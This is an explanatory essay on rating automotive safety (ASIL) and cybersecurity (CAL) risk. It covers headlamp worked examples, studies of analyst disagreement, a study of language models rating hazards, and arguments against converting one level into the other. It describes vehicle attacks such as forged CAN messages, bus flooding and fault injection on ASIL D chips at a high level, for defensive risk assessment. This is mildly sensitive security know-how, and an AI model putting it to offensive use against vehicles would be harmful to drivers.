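| Change | ASIL | Attack feasibility | Risk value | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | Low (24 points) | 3 | 4 |
| Drivers spend more time on unlit roads (E4) | C | Low (24) | 3 | 4 |
| The vehicle cannot exceed 30 km/h | A | Low (24) | 2 | 4 |
| Someone publishes an exploit | B | High (9) | 5 | 4 |
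| The car has no cellular link but keeps Bluetooth | B | Very low (27) | 2 | 4 |
| The car has no wireless links, only the diagnostic connector | B | Very low (27) | 2 | 2 |
| The attack works only on a parked car | None | Low (24) | 2 | 4 |

More driving on unlit roads raises only the ASIL, because neither the risk value nor the CAL uses exposure here.

A lower top speed makes the crash less severe. Merola and colleagues rate a collision with a tree at under 30 km/h as severity 2, which corresponds to a major impact. The ASIL falls to A and the risk value to 2. The CAL stays at 4 because the grid assigns that level to both major and severe impacts when the attacker has network access.

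After someone publishes an exploit, a proficient attacker might need only a week and public information. The window of opportunity and the equipment stay the same, so the total is 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9. The risk value rises from 3 to 5. As in the braking example, the CAL doesn't change, and neither does the ASIL.

Removing the cellular link is not enough to lower the CAL, because an attacker could still get in over Bluetooth. Bluetooth counts as adjacent access, which also gives CAL 4 when the impact is severe. The attack is harder because the attacker has to stay close to a moving car, so the window of opportunity becomes moderate, which adds 3 points.

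If the carmaker removes Bluetooth as well, only physical access through the diagnostic connector remains, and the CAL falls to 2. The attack might now need one expert instead of several (6 points) and only standard equipment (0), but the window of opportunity is rated difficult (10) because the attacker must secretly attach a device inside someone else's car. The time and knowledge ratings don't change, so the total is again 27. The ASIL stays at B because the lamps can still fail by themselves.

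The last row assumes that the owner returns to the car after dark, finds that the lamps won't come on and leaves it parked. Nobody gets hurt, so the severity is S0 and this event has no ASIL. Kugler Maag explains that a HARA considers only physical injury and damage to health, which excludes being stranded. The lamps as a whole would still have ASIL B because they could fail during a night drive.

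In the TARA, the owner's loss of an important vehicle function is a major operational impact. Abouelnaga and Jakobs note that when one threat leads to several damage scenarios, each scenario has its own risk value. The same forged message can therefore have a risk value of 3 for the crash and 2 for the parked car, although both have CAL 4. A team may reasonably doubt that a stranded owner justifies as much rigour as a fatal crash, but rating the operational impact as moderate would lower the level only to CAL 3.

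### What the engineers have to do

The ASIL B goal in AUTOSAR's example is "Prevent total loss of low beam". The system may leave the road dark for no more than 500 milliseconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels about 11 metres. AUTOSAR divides the 500 milliseconds into 200 to detect the fault, 200 for a halogen bulb to reach full brightness and 100 in reserve.

To meet the goal, engineers power the left and right lamps through independent circuits, so no single fault can put out both. The system measures the current through each bulb and warns the driver if one fails. If both fail, the control unit turns on the daytime running lights, although AUTOSAR cautions that this fallback would probably not satisfy the approval rules. The team can develop each lamp circuit to ASIL A through decomposition. It can also develop the software that sends the brightness commands at QM, because an ASIL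 B function checks whether the lamps came on.

If exposure raises the goal to ASIL C, the hardware targets become binding and the company must arrange an independent assessment. An event with no ASIL needs only ordinary quality management, but the security team still has to deal with any threat that leads to it.

At CAL 4, the engineers must show with the greatest rigour that an outsider can't forge a lamp request. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021) sets out an argument for ISO/SAE's example headlamp system. The argument starts from the claim that the system is acceptably secure and works down through assets, threats and attack paths to requirements that the team can test. For example, the receiver on the cellular path must verify that data comes from a valid sender. The team attaches test results as evidence, and separately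 argues that the list of threats is complete and that the evidence is good enough.

Mohamad compared this structure with practice at Volvo Trucks, with help from a security expert there, and found that it largely matched the company's design work. Its engineers derive goals for the integrity and availability of headlamp control, write requirements for the components, test against them and keep the results. The comparison covers only one company, but it suggests that the argument could use documents engineers already produce.

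For the car with only a diagnostic connector, CAL 2 would allow a narrower set of checks. The team might test the gateway's filtering and the message interfaces thoroughly but leave out a long penetration test.

If the carmaker accepts risk values up to 2, the original risk of 3 requires TAF 3. The attack path is one point short of that target, so a small change in one estimate would meet it on paper. Verifying the sender of each message would be a more convincing improvement.

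After someone publishes an exploit, the team repeats the affected part of the TARA and develops a fix, such as a stricter gateway rule, with the rigour CAL 4 requires. If the fix changes the lamp software, the team must also check that the lamps still meet the ASIL B safety goal.

### Tests and reviews that can serve both

Reviewing the possible failures jointly can save work. Dantas and Nigam treat every safety failure as a possible threat because, they say, both standards recommend it. The reviewers can also agree just once that the crash could be fatal, which determines both the severity and the safety impact.

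The security team must not reuse the safety team's estimate of how likely a failure is. Dantas and Nigam exclude a fault in the lamp message channel from their safety goals because it is so unlikely, but an attacker with access to the CAN bus could easily cause the same loss of communication by flooding the bus.

AUTOSAR's design shows why the two teams should also review each other's protective measures. Its control unit receives the ignition status over the CAN bus and turns the low beam on if communication fails for 200 milliseconds, so an attacker who only blocked the message would leave the lamps on. But the unit also turns the low beam off when the ignition is off. A correctly formatted message falsely reporting that the ignition is off could therefore turn off the lamps on a moving car without triggering the communication check.

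Checking the sender would help, but the check takes time, and Dantas and Nigam warn that a firewall can accidentally block messages that safety depends on. The team could examine both problems in one test by loading the bus heavily, sending genuine and forged messages through the gateway, and measuring how long the lamps stay dark. The security team needs to know that the forged messages fail, and the safety team needs to know that the genuine ones arrive in time.

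*SaSeVAL* (2021), a method for validating safety-critical systems against attack, uses the safety goals from the HARA as test objectives. A higher ASIL can justify more testing. For the headlamps, testers would attack the system and count any total loss of low beam lasting more than 500 milliseconds as a failure.

Some evidence can support only one of the two ratings. Calculations of how often bulbs and circuits fail do not cover forged messages, and two independent lamp circuits offer no protection if one false command switches off both. Even hardware built for the highest ASIL may not resist an attacker. Breier and Hou cite work showing that deliberately induced faults can affect ASIL D-certified lockstep microcontrollers, which run the same program on two cores and compare the results.

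## Whether different analysts reach the same ratings

AUTOSAR's engineers rated a total loss of light on a dark road ASIL B, while Dantas and Nigam rated much the same failure ASIL C. This disagreement matters because the level can be no more dependable than the judgements behind it. Researchers call a method reliable if different teams reach the same result with it, and valid if the result is right. According to a review of risk analysis cited by Khastgir and colleagues, prescribing one method can make teams' results converge without making them accurate.

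### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues, from the University of Warwick, tested the reliability of the HARA in a workshop with twelve experts from Europe and North America. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in the international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The other four applied the same principles in development work.

The experts rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The pod had an emergency stop button but no steering wheel or pedals. In one event the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes when it shouldn't. Three groups of four rated both events in each of four 25-minute rounds. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds, though each group kept its moderator. Before the third round they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability.

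| Round | Rules | ASILs for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | ASILs for unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | Three different levels, up to two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two steps apart | A, A and A |

The groups differed most in the second round, when two rated the collision ASIL C and the third rated it QM. The ASIL C rating would have required binding hardware targets and an independent assessment, while QM would have required ordinary quality management.

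At first, the rules did not bring the groups' ratings closer together. The groups had the same members in the second and third rounds, so the researchers could compare their ratings directly. All three groups rated the collision S3 without the rules, but two changed to S2 with the rules. The controllability ratings also became more spread out for both events.

In the last round, all three groups gave unintended braking ASIL A, but they combined different ratings to get there. One group rated the severity S2 and the others S1. Since the ASIL depends on the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability ratings, the first group must have rated exposure or controllability lower than the others did.

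Khastgir and colleagues conclude that rules can make a HARA more reliable, but two events and three groups are limited evidence for that. They had no comparison group that continued without the rules. By the last round, the experts had discussed the same two events for 75 minutes, and that alone could have brought some of them closer to agreement.

The rules also had faults. The researchers had shortened them for the workshop and left out the type of collision, so the experts made their own assumptions about it. Some entries look odd. For example, if the pod can brake hard but is within 6 metres of an obstacle and less than a second from hitting it, the rules give C2 below 11 km/h and C1 between 11 and 16 km/h, which rates the faster pod as easier to control. The researchers had asked the experts not to question the rules' validity.

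They wrote no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4. But for the collision, exposure varied more than either of the other ratings. One group said experts from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently, and said they needed to know what environment the pod was meant for.

### Judging what a driver can control

Engineers need expert opinion most when they rate controllability, because tests with ordinary drivers can support only modest claims. Under RESPONSE 3, a code of practice for driver assistance systems, a system passes if 20 ordinary drivers try it and none fails. If only 85 per cent of all drivers could cope, the chance of 20 successes would be 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 4 per cent, so a pass is fair evidence that the true share is higher. C1 requires that 99 per cent of drivers can cope, and to support that claim in the same way, engineers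 would need to test about 300 drivers without a failure.

The code also allows expert review. In *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, Galaske, Farid and Bengler tested whether experts agree with each other more than ordinary drivers do. They compared 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments with 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance. Everyone drove the same simulator and faced four critical situations twice each. In two of them, a steering assistant suddenly pulled the car to the right on a straight road. In the other two, an automated car prompted the driver to take over because of an obstacle ahead, while the driver was doing a search task on the car's screen.

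After each situation, the participants rated how disturbing it had been. The spread of ratings differed statistically significantly between the experts and the other participants in only one of the eight situations. The experts' median rating was more critical in all eight, but significantly so in only three. Repeating a situation changed the experts' ratings about as much as the other participants' ratings.

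A company therefore cannot assume that a few experts will give as precise an answer as a larger group of ordinary drivers. The result does not apply directly to a HARA, because the participants used a disturbance scale instead of the controllability classes and rated alone, whereas a HARA team discusses each event. Galaske and colleagues had 52 participants, so they could also have missed a modest difference in spread.

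### Unclear definitions and coarse classes

Some disagreement comes from the definitions, because two teams can both follow the standard and still reach different ratings if one imagines a crash and the other looks up accident statistics. In *Agonising over ASILs*, Ellims and Monkhouse describe having trouble rating an electric motor built into a car's wheel, which can pull the car to one side if it fails. When they pictured a single crash, S3 seemed hard to avoid except at the lowest speeds. But the suggested band for S3 requires more than a 10 per cent chance of critical or worse injuries, and fewer than 10 per cent of accidents in the statistics they consulted were that bad.

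Defining the situation more narrowly doesn't settle the rating, because it tends to raise severity while lowering exposure. Accidents of all kinds are common and mostly not severe, while a specific kind, such as a car hitting a pedestrian at speed, is rarer and worse. Ellims and Monkhouse compare severity and exposure to the two ends of a seesaw. They also ask whether exposure should depend on who is at risk. Drivers often use motorways but rarely meet a cyclist on one, so the same fault could be rated E4 for the car's occupants and E1 or even E0 for cyclists.

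Ellims and Monkhouse's larger complaint is that engineers give ASILs too much attention. A rigorous process is good at finding errors only if the engineers know what an error looks like. If a safety goal relies on drivers to shift into neutral after a failure, which takes conscious thought, building the system to ASIL D would not shorten their reaction time. Ellims and Monkhouse instead studied how drivers react. They set off motor faults in a test car, estimated reaction times for 89 runs, and found that drivers corrected the steering by reflex, much as they do in a gust of wind. They then limited the permitted pull to what would take the car to the edge of its lane.

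They are surely right that a correct goal matters more than a correct level, but their evidence comes from one project. A wrong level still does damage, because an ASIL that is too low removes reviews and tests that the part needs. Engineers also need the same knowledge of drivers to rate controllability well as they do to write a good goal.

Krisper raises a different problem, which is that analysts who agree on every class may still rank the risks incorrectly. For example, two events may both be rated S3. The first can occur in a situation that takes up 11 per cent of operating time (E4), and 1.1 per cent of drivers would fail to avoid the harm (C2). The second can occur in a situation that takes up 9 per cent of operating time (E3), and 9 per cent of drivers would fail (also C2). The first event gets ASIL C and the second ASIL B. Yet if the malfunction occurs at a random moment, the chance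 of harm is about 0.12 per cent for the first and 0.81 per cent for the second, so the event with the lower level is almost seven times as likely to hurt someone.

Krisper calls this risk inversion. It happens because each class covers a wide range and has a sharp cutoff. Two analysts who estimate exposure at 9 and 11 per cent give ratings a level apart, while two who estimate it at 11 and 90 per cent give the same rating. He adds that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and that the same person may rate the same event differently on another day.

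He would have analysts estimate ranges for the actual quantities and combine them by simulation. They could then see how uncertain a result is, and a small difference of opinion would change the result only slightly. But experts would still have to supply the ranges, often with no more data than they have now. He concedes that using numbers does not help when everyone has forgotten a factor.

### How closely language models match engineers

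Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested whether language models could take over some of this work. They collected 3,000 cases from HARAs that certified engineers carried out in industrial projects. All the cases concern the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and other road users vary. They gave each of nine models a scenario and three worked examples and asked it to describe the hazard and choose the ratings.

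The models did well at naming the people at risk but poorly at the ratings. Wu and colleagues scored them using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts every level equally, so a model can't score well just by getting the most common level right. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the ASIL, 0.261, and matched the engineers' ASIL in 41.5 per cent of cases. Another model matched the engineers' ASIL in 53.3 per cent of cases but had a slightly lower macro-F1, because QM is so common in the data.

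Controllability was again the hardest to rate, with a best score of 0.216, against 0.514 for severity. In one case, a car is already slowing from 40 km/h when someone crosses the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could easily cope and rated controllability C1, which gave ASIL B. A model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, which gave ASIL D.

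The nine models made a dangerous error more often when asked to write out their reasoning first. The share of ASIL A, B and C events that they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that worked out ratings from facts such as the difference in speed between two vehicles. It scored 0.171 for the ASIL, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

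Newer models may do better than these. It is also unclear how well a second team of engineers would do. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90 per cent of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. However, the two had trained together and were checking existing answers. The groups in the Warwick workshop had no existing answers to check and often disagreed, so some of the gap between the models and the reference ratings may be ordinary disagreement between experts.

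### Attack feasibility depends on the method and the attacker

Analysts who carry out a TARA can also disagree because ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for rating attack feasibility. According to Costantino and colleagues, Powley found these methods neither equivalent nor interchangeable, and warned that companies could make misinformed decisions about risk as a result.

Methods that use the same inputs can produce much closer ratings. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting compared the attack-potential method with the older HEAVENS method, which uses the same factors except elapsed time. The two methods gave the same rating for 189 of the 256 possible combinations of the four shared factors. HEAVENS gave a higher rating for 55 and a lower one for 12, never by more than one level.

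That result is weaker than it seems, because Röttgermann and colleagues did not vary elapsed time independently but set it to half the total of the other four factors. In practice, an attack that needs an expert and special equipment might take a day or half a year. They also assumed that everyone had already agreed on the inputs. They expect different experts to choose different inputs, and the other two methods in the standard to differ more from attack potential than HEAVENS does.

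Companies that use the attack-potential method have also criticized it. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) reports, according to Breier and Hou, that the method gives inconsistent results which often don't reflect reality. The paper singles out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand in very different ways. This factor can add from 0 to 10 points, while the band for medium feasibility is only 6 points wide.

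Breier and Hou's calculations show how much the ratings of hardware attacks can vary for the same hardware. The table gives only their attack-potential ratings, with the points in brackets, because the other two methods rate every physical attack very low. The four attacks target hardware with no specific protection. A "follower" repeats an attack that someone else has published.

| Attack | First attacker, with own or spare unit | Follower, with own or spare unit | Follower in a repair workshop | Follower, on someone else's car |
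|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the memory through an open debugging port | High (4) | High (3) | High (7) | High (13) |
| Disturbing the supply voltage to get past an access check | Medium (14) | High (8) | High (12) | Medium (18) |
| Working out a secret key from the chip's power consumption | Medium (14) | High (8) | High (12) | Medium (18) |
| Firing an electromagnetic pulse while the chip checks its software | Very low (27) | High (11) | Medium (15) | Low (21) |

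The last row contains all four possible ratings. The first attacker may need up to six months (17 points), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 27. A later attacker who has the published instructions needs no more than a week, so the points for time drop from 17 to 1 and the total falls to 11. More limited access adds 4 or 10 points, which raises that total to 15 or 21.

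Two careful analysts could therefore use the same method on the same chip and report opposite results, only because they had different attackers in mind. However, Breier and Hou worked out these ratings themselves and did not measure how often separate teams disagree. They leave that to a future study.

### Easy agreement on the attack vector

None of these researchers measured whether different analysts assign the same CAL, so how consistently engineers rate CALs remains an open question.

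Analysts may agree more on cybersecurity assurance levels than on feasibility, because to choose an attack vector they only have to decide which of four kinds of access the attacker needs. They don't have to guess how many weeks an attack would take or how skilled the attacker would be. They can still disagree about which step of the attack counts, as with the fleet-wide key that an attacker extracts from a spare unit. They also have to rate the impact, and for safety they use the same severity scale that the experts in Warwick disagreed over.

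A study of CAL agreement would have to compare the ratings behind the final level as well as the level itself, because different ratings can give the same CAL. If an attacker can get in over a network, major and severe impact both give CAL 4, so two analysts could disagree about whether a crash would be fatal and still report the same CAL.

The attack vector also does not measure how well a part resists attack. If every team treated extraction of the fleet-wide key as a physical attack with major impact, they would all assign CAL 1, no matter how easy the key was to read.

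Breier and Hou rate seven possible physical attacks on a hypothetical gateway. With the attack-vector method, all seven have a risk value of 1 or 2. Breier and Hou describe 3 as a common threshold for action, and a company that acts only on values of 3 and above would address none of the attacks. Under Breier and Hou's own rules, five of the seven have a value of 4 or 5.

### Training, reference cases and evidence

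The simplest way to improve agreement is to train analysts on the same examples. The Warwick experts asked for more worked examples and clearer instructions before using the rules. The engineers who reviewed cases for Wu and colleagues first went through definitions and borderline cases together, which may help explain why they agreed so often. A company could also have a second team repeat the analysis independently. Khastgir and colleagues consider this too slow and expensive for the car industry, but a company could do it for a sample of events to learn how much its ratings vary.

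Other proposals change the rating scales or how analysts choose the ratings. Greiner and colleagues suggest modified scales for attack potential. Breier and Hou mention work by Kamtam and colleagues, who estimate the window of opportunity by simulation instead of asking experts. For controllability, Ellims and Monkhouse list questions such as whether the driver will notice the failure, through which senses, and whether the right response is automatic. If two teams write down their answers, they can at least see where they disagree.

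Breier and Hou go further and set rules for the assumptions that caused the ratings in their table to vary. Analysts must assume the attacker is a follower unless they have evidence that each unit needs fresh study. They must choose the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the damage, and treat technical knowledge as public unless they can show that it isn't. Until they have evidence that a part resists attack, they must give it no credit for doing so and use reference points derived from published attacks instead.

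In one example, a security chip holds keys unique to each car, and the impact of losing them is severe. The chip's supplier provides a summary of an evaluation that covers this exact use. The evidence supports a total of 27 points, so attack feasibility is very low and the risk value is 2. Without the summary, the total would be 8 points and the risk value 5.

A supplier's description of its protection would not be enough. Breier and Hou cite a cipher protected by a parity check, which detects a single changed bit. The check proved ineffective against a laser, which typically changes several neighbouring bits at once.

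With this rule, two teams that know nothing about a chip's resistance should reach the same rating, whereas before each would have guessed. They may still disagree about whether a particular evaluation covers the part in question. The reference points are also a matter of judgement, and Breier and Hou acknowledge that other analysts might choose different ones.

They checked the approach against their ten published attacks. If the impact was at least major, their rules would have required test results for eight of the attacks and an evaluation summary for the other two. But all ten attacks had succeeded, so the check could not show how often the rules would make a company pay to test hardware that was already strong enough.

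## The dispute over converting one level into the other

An ASIL comes from severity, exposure and controllability, while the example CAL scheme uses impact and attack vector. Neither standard's method converts one level into the other. Engineers who already have an ASIL might hope to avoid a second analysis by converting it directly, and the obvious table would turn ASIL A into CAL 1, B into CAL 2, C into CAL 3 and D into CAL 4.

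### Why people want a conversion

A carmaker that buys a control unit has to tell the supplier how thorough the safety and security work must be. One number would be easier to put in a contract than two. In *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements* (2018), Rosenstatter and Olovsson note that carmakers increasingly depend on complex modules from other companies. They expect a shared framework with strict requirements to make these modules easier to specify.

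Companies would also like to reuse what they know. ISO 26262 is widely accepted in the car industry, so Rosenstatter and Olovsson think a similar security framework would take much less time to introduce. But they also say that close harmonisation may not suit security, because safety and security differ in fundamental ways. Costantino and colleagues later mapped the links between ISO/SAE 21434 and earlier car standards and found a strong correlation with ISO 26262.

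An ASIL D part intuitively seems to need the strongest security, because a steering malfunction can kill people whether it is accidental or deliberately caused.

In *IEC TR 63069*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) describes a less respectable motive for converting one level into the other. His example comes from industrial control. Engineers there use safety integrity levels (SILs) from IEC 61508, the standard that ISO 26262 adapts, and security levels (SLs) from IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial control security. Suppose a company wants to use a white-list filter, which lets through only approved messages, in a safety function rated SIL 3. The filter needs the development records for SIL 3, which run to nearly sixty documents. Its developers never produced them because they were writing security software, but they can show that the filter has SL 3. The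 easiest solution is to claim that SL 3 corresponds to SIL 3, and a slick company tries to write that claim into a standard. Ladkin had dealt with such attempts at least four times in a few years.

The steering intuition, that an ASIL D part needs strong security, is a claim about what engineers should do. The company with the filter claims that work done for one level proves the other has been met, which is much harder to defend.

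### The attacker picks the driving situation

An ASIL is lower when the dangerous driving situation is rare. Suppose a fault that weakens engine braking matters only on long mountain descents, which most drivers meet a few times a year. With severity S3, exposure E2 and controllability C2, the digits add up to 7 and the safety goal gets ASIL A.

An attacker with a remote connection could wait for a descent. Changing the exposure rating from E2 to E4 would raise the same loss of engine braking from ASIL A to ASIL C. A table that converted ASIL A to CAL 1 would therefore require the least rigour based on an exposure rating that the attacker can bypass by waiting.

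The EVITA project left exposure out of its method, which uses severity, the probability that an attack succeeds and, for threats to safety, controllability. Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues, who explain the method in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks* (2009), assume that somebody will carry out any attack that is possible and promises even a small benefit.

The best reply to the argument that an attacker can wait for a dangerous situation is that some attackers cannot. *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009), EVITA's longer report, describes malicious code with a timer that forces all vehicles to halt at once. The attacker could choose when this happened, but not what situation each car was in. If 200,000 affected cars were on the road at the time, and the dangerous situation took up 0.5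 per cent of driving time, about 1,000 of them would be in it.

Engineers can still use exposure to estimate how many victims an attack would have. That estimate gives no reason to lower the level, since an attack that endangers 1,000 cars at once is worse than a fault in one. If waiting for the right situation makes an attack harder, engineers can count that difficulty under the window of opportunity when they rate attack feasibility.

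### Taking away the driver's way out

Controllability is open to a similar objection, since an attacker may also disable the warnings or the steering assistance that the driver would need.

EVITA nevertheless kept controllability, rated from 1, where a normal human response usually avoids an accident, to 4, where nothing a person does can influence the situation. In the project's risk table, the risk level for any threat that could injure someone equals the sum of safety severity (1 to 4), attack probability (1 to 5) and controllability (1 to 4), minus 4. Negative results count as 0. Results above 7 appear as "7+", which marks risks that people are unlikely to accept.

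Henniger and colleagues apply the method to a car that brakes automatically when another vehicle warns of an emergency. They rate unauthorised braking as severity 2 and controllability 2. The easiest attack is to fake a braking event nearby, with a probability of 4, so the safety risk is 2 + 4 + 2 − 4 = 4. A harder attack, corrupting the controller for chassis and safety functions, has a probability of 2, which gives a risk of 2.

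Both attacks have the same controllability because EVITA rates it once, for the attacker's overall goal. But a fake warning only triggers the brakes. Corrupting the controller might also let an attacker stop the car from responding to the driver. If engineers rated the corrupted controller separately and gave it a controllability of 4, its risk would rise from 2 to 4, the same as for the fake warning.

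EVITA's example counters the claim that controllability has no place in security, but it doesn't help anyone convert an ASIL. The safety team rated controllability for an accidental fault in a car whose other systems were working. The security team would have to rate it again for each attack, and the ASIL doesn't show which controllability rating was used.

### One attack on two channels

ASIL decomposition relies on two redundant parts rarely failing together by chance. An attacker who finds a flaw in software that both parts share can exploit it in both within seconds.

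Redundancy can even make an attack possible. Rosenstatter and Olovsson describe an attack on a pair of redundant modules in which each module treats the other as active while the attacker sends the messages. They also note that an attack method that works on one car may work on every car of that model, or every car with parts from the same supplier.

Converting levels after decomposition would make this worse. If engineers split an ASIL D braking requirement between a control program at QM and a monitor at ASIL D, the conversion table would give the monitor CAL 4 and the control program no CAL. Yet the control program may well be the part with the network connection, and an attacker who took it over could use it to attack the monitor.

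A safety engineer could reply that redundancy also makes some attacks harder. If the two redundant parts run different software from different suppliers, the attacker may need two exploits instead of one. Breier and Hou list redundant checks among the countermeasures to attacks that deliberately cause errors in a chip.

That is a good argument for redundancy, but the safety team's analysis of dependent failures is not enough to support it. The analysis covers causes such as a shared power supply or clock. Two circuits that share neither can still be open to the same attack, so the team would also have to look for shared passwords, a shared update server and any network that reaches both.

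### Fault injection on ASIL D processors

Many ASIL D systems use lockstep processors, which compare the results of two cores. If radiation flips a bit in one core, the results no longer match and the chip can react. According to InfoconDB's summary of the 2017 conference talk *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security*, people commonly thought that lockstep would also prevent fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to cause errors in its computation.

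The speakers analysed a few ASIL D chips from different vendors and found that lockstep did not prevent fault injection. Wiersma and Pareja report in *Safety != Security*, published the same year, that the safety mechanisms did not protect the chips adequately and that manufacturers would need further countermeasures. Each test setup took about a week to prepare, but once an attacker has found the best settings, repeating the attack takes less than an hour.

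Two cores may share a supply voltage or read the same data from memory. If a disturbance corrupts something they share, both cores can make the same mistake, and the comparison shows no difference.

Breier and Hou estimate that equipment for inducing faults costs only tens of US dollars if it disturbs the supply voltage and a few hundred if it uses electromagnetic pulses. A fault can make a processor skip a single instruction, which is enough to let altered software through if that instruction would have rejected it.

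An attack that takes an expert one week, using public information, specialised equipment and a spare unit, scores only 11 attack-potential points, which counts as high attack feasibility. A chip with the highest safety rating can still be vulnerable to such an attack.

Chipmakers can fairly reply that they never promised protection against attacks, since the requirements for ASIL D do not mention security. Some of these attacks also add little to what an attacker could do anyway. Breier and Hou give the example of a fault that only restarts a control unit. Anyone who can reach the unit's part of the CAN bus could silence it more easily by flooding the bus with messages.

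The finding refutes the claim that an ASIL D certificate is evidence of security. If anything, it strengthens the intuition that safety-critical systems such as steering need strong security, because engineers who know that their most safety-critical chips are vulnerable have more reason to protect them.

### Harm that has no ASIL

*Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach* (Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, 2021) lists loss of privacy, fraud and the loss of functions that matter to the user but not to safety among the possible consequences of an attack. A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) covers none of these, so they have no ASIL to convert into a cybersecurity assurance level.

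Ruddle and colleagues give the example of electronic road tolls, where an attacker might raise another driver's bill, avoid paying his own or steal bank details. EVITA rates a loss of about €10 as class 1, about €100 as class 2 and about €1,000 as class 3. Tracking a driver is also class 3, the same class as a fatal injury in one vehicle. However, EVITA keeps the four kinds of harm separate and does not suggest that harms in the same class are equally bad.

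People who favour conversion could limit it to safety and let the security team rate everything else. This works, but it removes much of the benefit, because the security team would still have to list the assets, work out the attack paths and rate the impacts. By then it would have nearly everything it needs to set the CAL without conversion.

Converting a CAL into an ASIL fails more plainly. Suppose attackers could steal payment details over the network and the team rated the financial impact as severe. The goal of protecting those details would get CAL 4, which a table that matches the levels in order would convert to ASIL D. The supplier would then have to meet the strictest targets for random hardware failure in a payment unit whose breakdown would injure nobody.

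### Failure rates and attack rates

Rajaram and Belz's article for Texas Instruments (2021) presents the hardware targets for ASILs, followed by the CAL grid. Only the ASIL targets include failure rates, such as 10 failures per billion hours at ASIL D. The article also mentions that SAE J3061, the older guidebook, has four "cybersecurity integrity levels", a name likely to make readers compare them with ASILs.

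A matching security target might allow no more than ten successful attacks per billion hours of driving, but engineers could not calculate whether a design met it. In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, Braband (2017) explains that targeted attacks do not occur at random, and that past data are a poor guide because the danger can change as soon as someone discovers a vulnerability. He calls it a fallacy to quantify reductions in security risk the way safety engineers do.

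The drafters of one part of IEC 62443 tried something close to this in 2015. Their example had engineers rank likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the ranks and divide by 4, which the draft treated as the tolerable risk. The target security level followed from the result:

security level = whole-number part of (likelihood × impact ÷ 4 − ¼), up to a maximum of 4

A likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 multiply to 8, which gives level 1. If both are 3, the product is 9 and the level is 2. In *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, Braband (2016) objects that the draft never justified the tolerable risk of 4. Like Krisper, he also objects that multiplying ranks is meaningless, since the drafters could have used letters, which can't be multiplied. The formula also gives a single number, although IEC 62443 sets separate levels for seven groups of requirements, such as data confidentiality and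 system integrity. The draft failed its vote and the committee had to start again.

ISO 26262 sets no numerical targets for ASIL A or for software, so the lack of such targets for CALs matters less than it might seem. For software, ASILs and CALs both guide how thoroughly engineers work, so people can at least compare the methods each scheme calls for.

Ladkin is sceptical even about the safety half of that comparison. He says a software rating in IEC 61508 means that the developers persuaded an assessor they had followed the tables and could present the documents. He finds it unclear what objective properties such software has. As a warning, he cites a security advisory about equipment that certain input values could disable, a kind of error that computer scientists knew how to control in the 1960s. He still thinks the tables do some good, because programmers have to learn about the methods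 to explain why they did or didn't use them.

A carmaker could therefore ignore the numerical targets when converting an ASIL into a CAL, but not when converting a CAL into an ASIL, because a penetration test gives no information about how often a resistor will fail.

### The links people have built

Rosenstatter and Olovsson modelled their security levels on ISO 26262 before ISO/SAE 21434 was published. They chose five levels, from 0 to 4, to match QM and the four ASILs. But they give a part six separate ratings, one each for authenticity, integrity, non-repudiation (being able to prove who did something), confidentiality, availability and authorisation. In their example, the ratings are 2, 3, 1, 0, 2 and 1, in that order. They argue that a single value could lead to too much protection in one respect and too little in another.

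The levels apply to the product as well as the process. At authenticity level 1, a control unit might have to verify new software when someone installs it. At level 3 it would verify the software at every start, and at level 4 it would also have to authenticate the messages it sends and receives. A supplier could label a module with the levels it can meet, and a carmaker could compare them with the levels it needs.

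Rosenstatter and Olovsson also put the ASIL in the same chart, as a seventh row, so that software architects can see both sets of demands on a part and check whether a security mechanism would interfere with a safety mechanism. The chart is not meant to equate the two scales, though a hurried reader might conclude that integrity level 3 equals ASIL C because the columns are headed 0 to 4 and, underneath, QM to D. Their follow-up paper, *Towards a Standardized Mapping from Automotive Security Levels to Security Mechanisms* (2018), assigns mechanisms and design rules to the levels. It keeps the method as close to ISO 26262 as possible so that existing organisations could realistically adopt it.

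Braband, who works on railway signalling at Siemens, finds no simple match between the security levels of IEC 62443 and SILs, because the security levels describe the attacker. SL 1 means protection against casual or unintended violations, SL 2 against deliberate attackers with simple means and few resources, and SL 3 and SL 4 against increasingly capable attackers.

SL 1 is the exception, because safety engineers already have to deal with operators' errors and foreseeable misuse, which are much the same as casual or unintended violations. Braband compared the 41 requirements for SL 1 with railway safety standards. The standards directly cover more than half, and signalling systems usually meet about another quarter as good practice. The remaining quarter mostly concern keeping the service available or tracing who did what.

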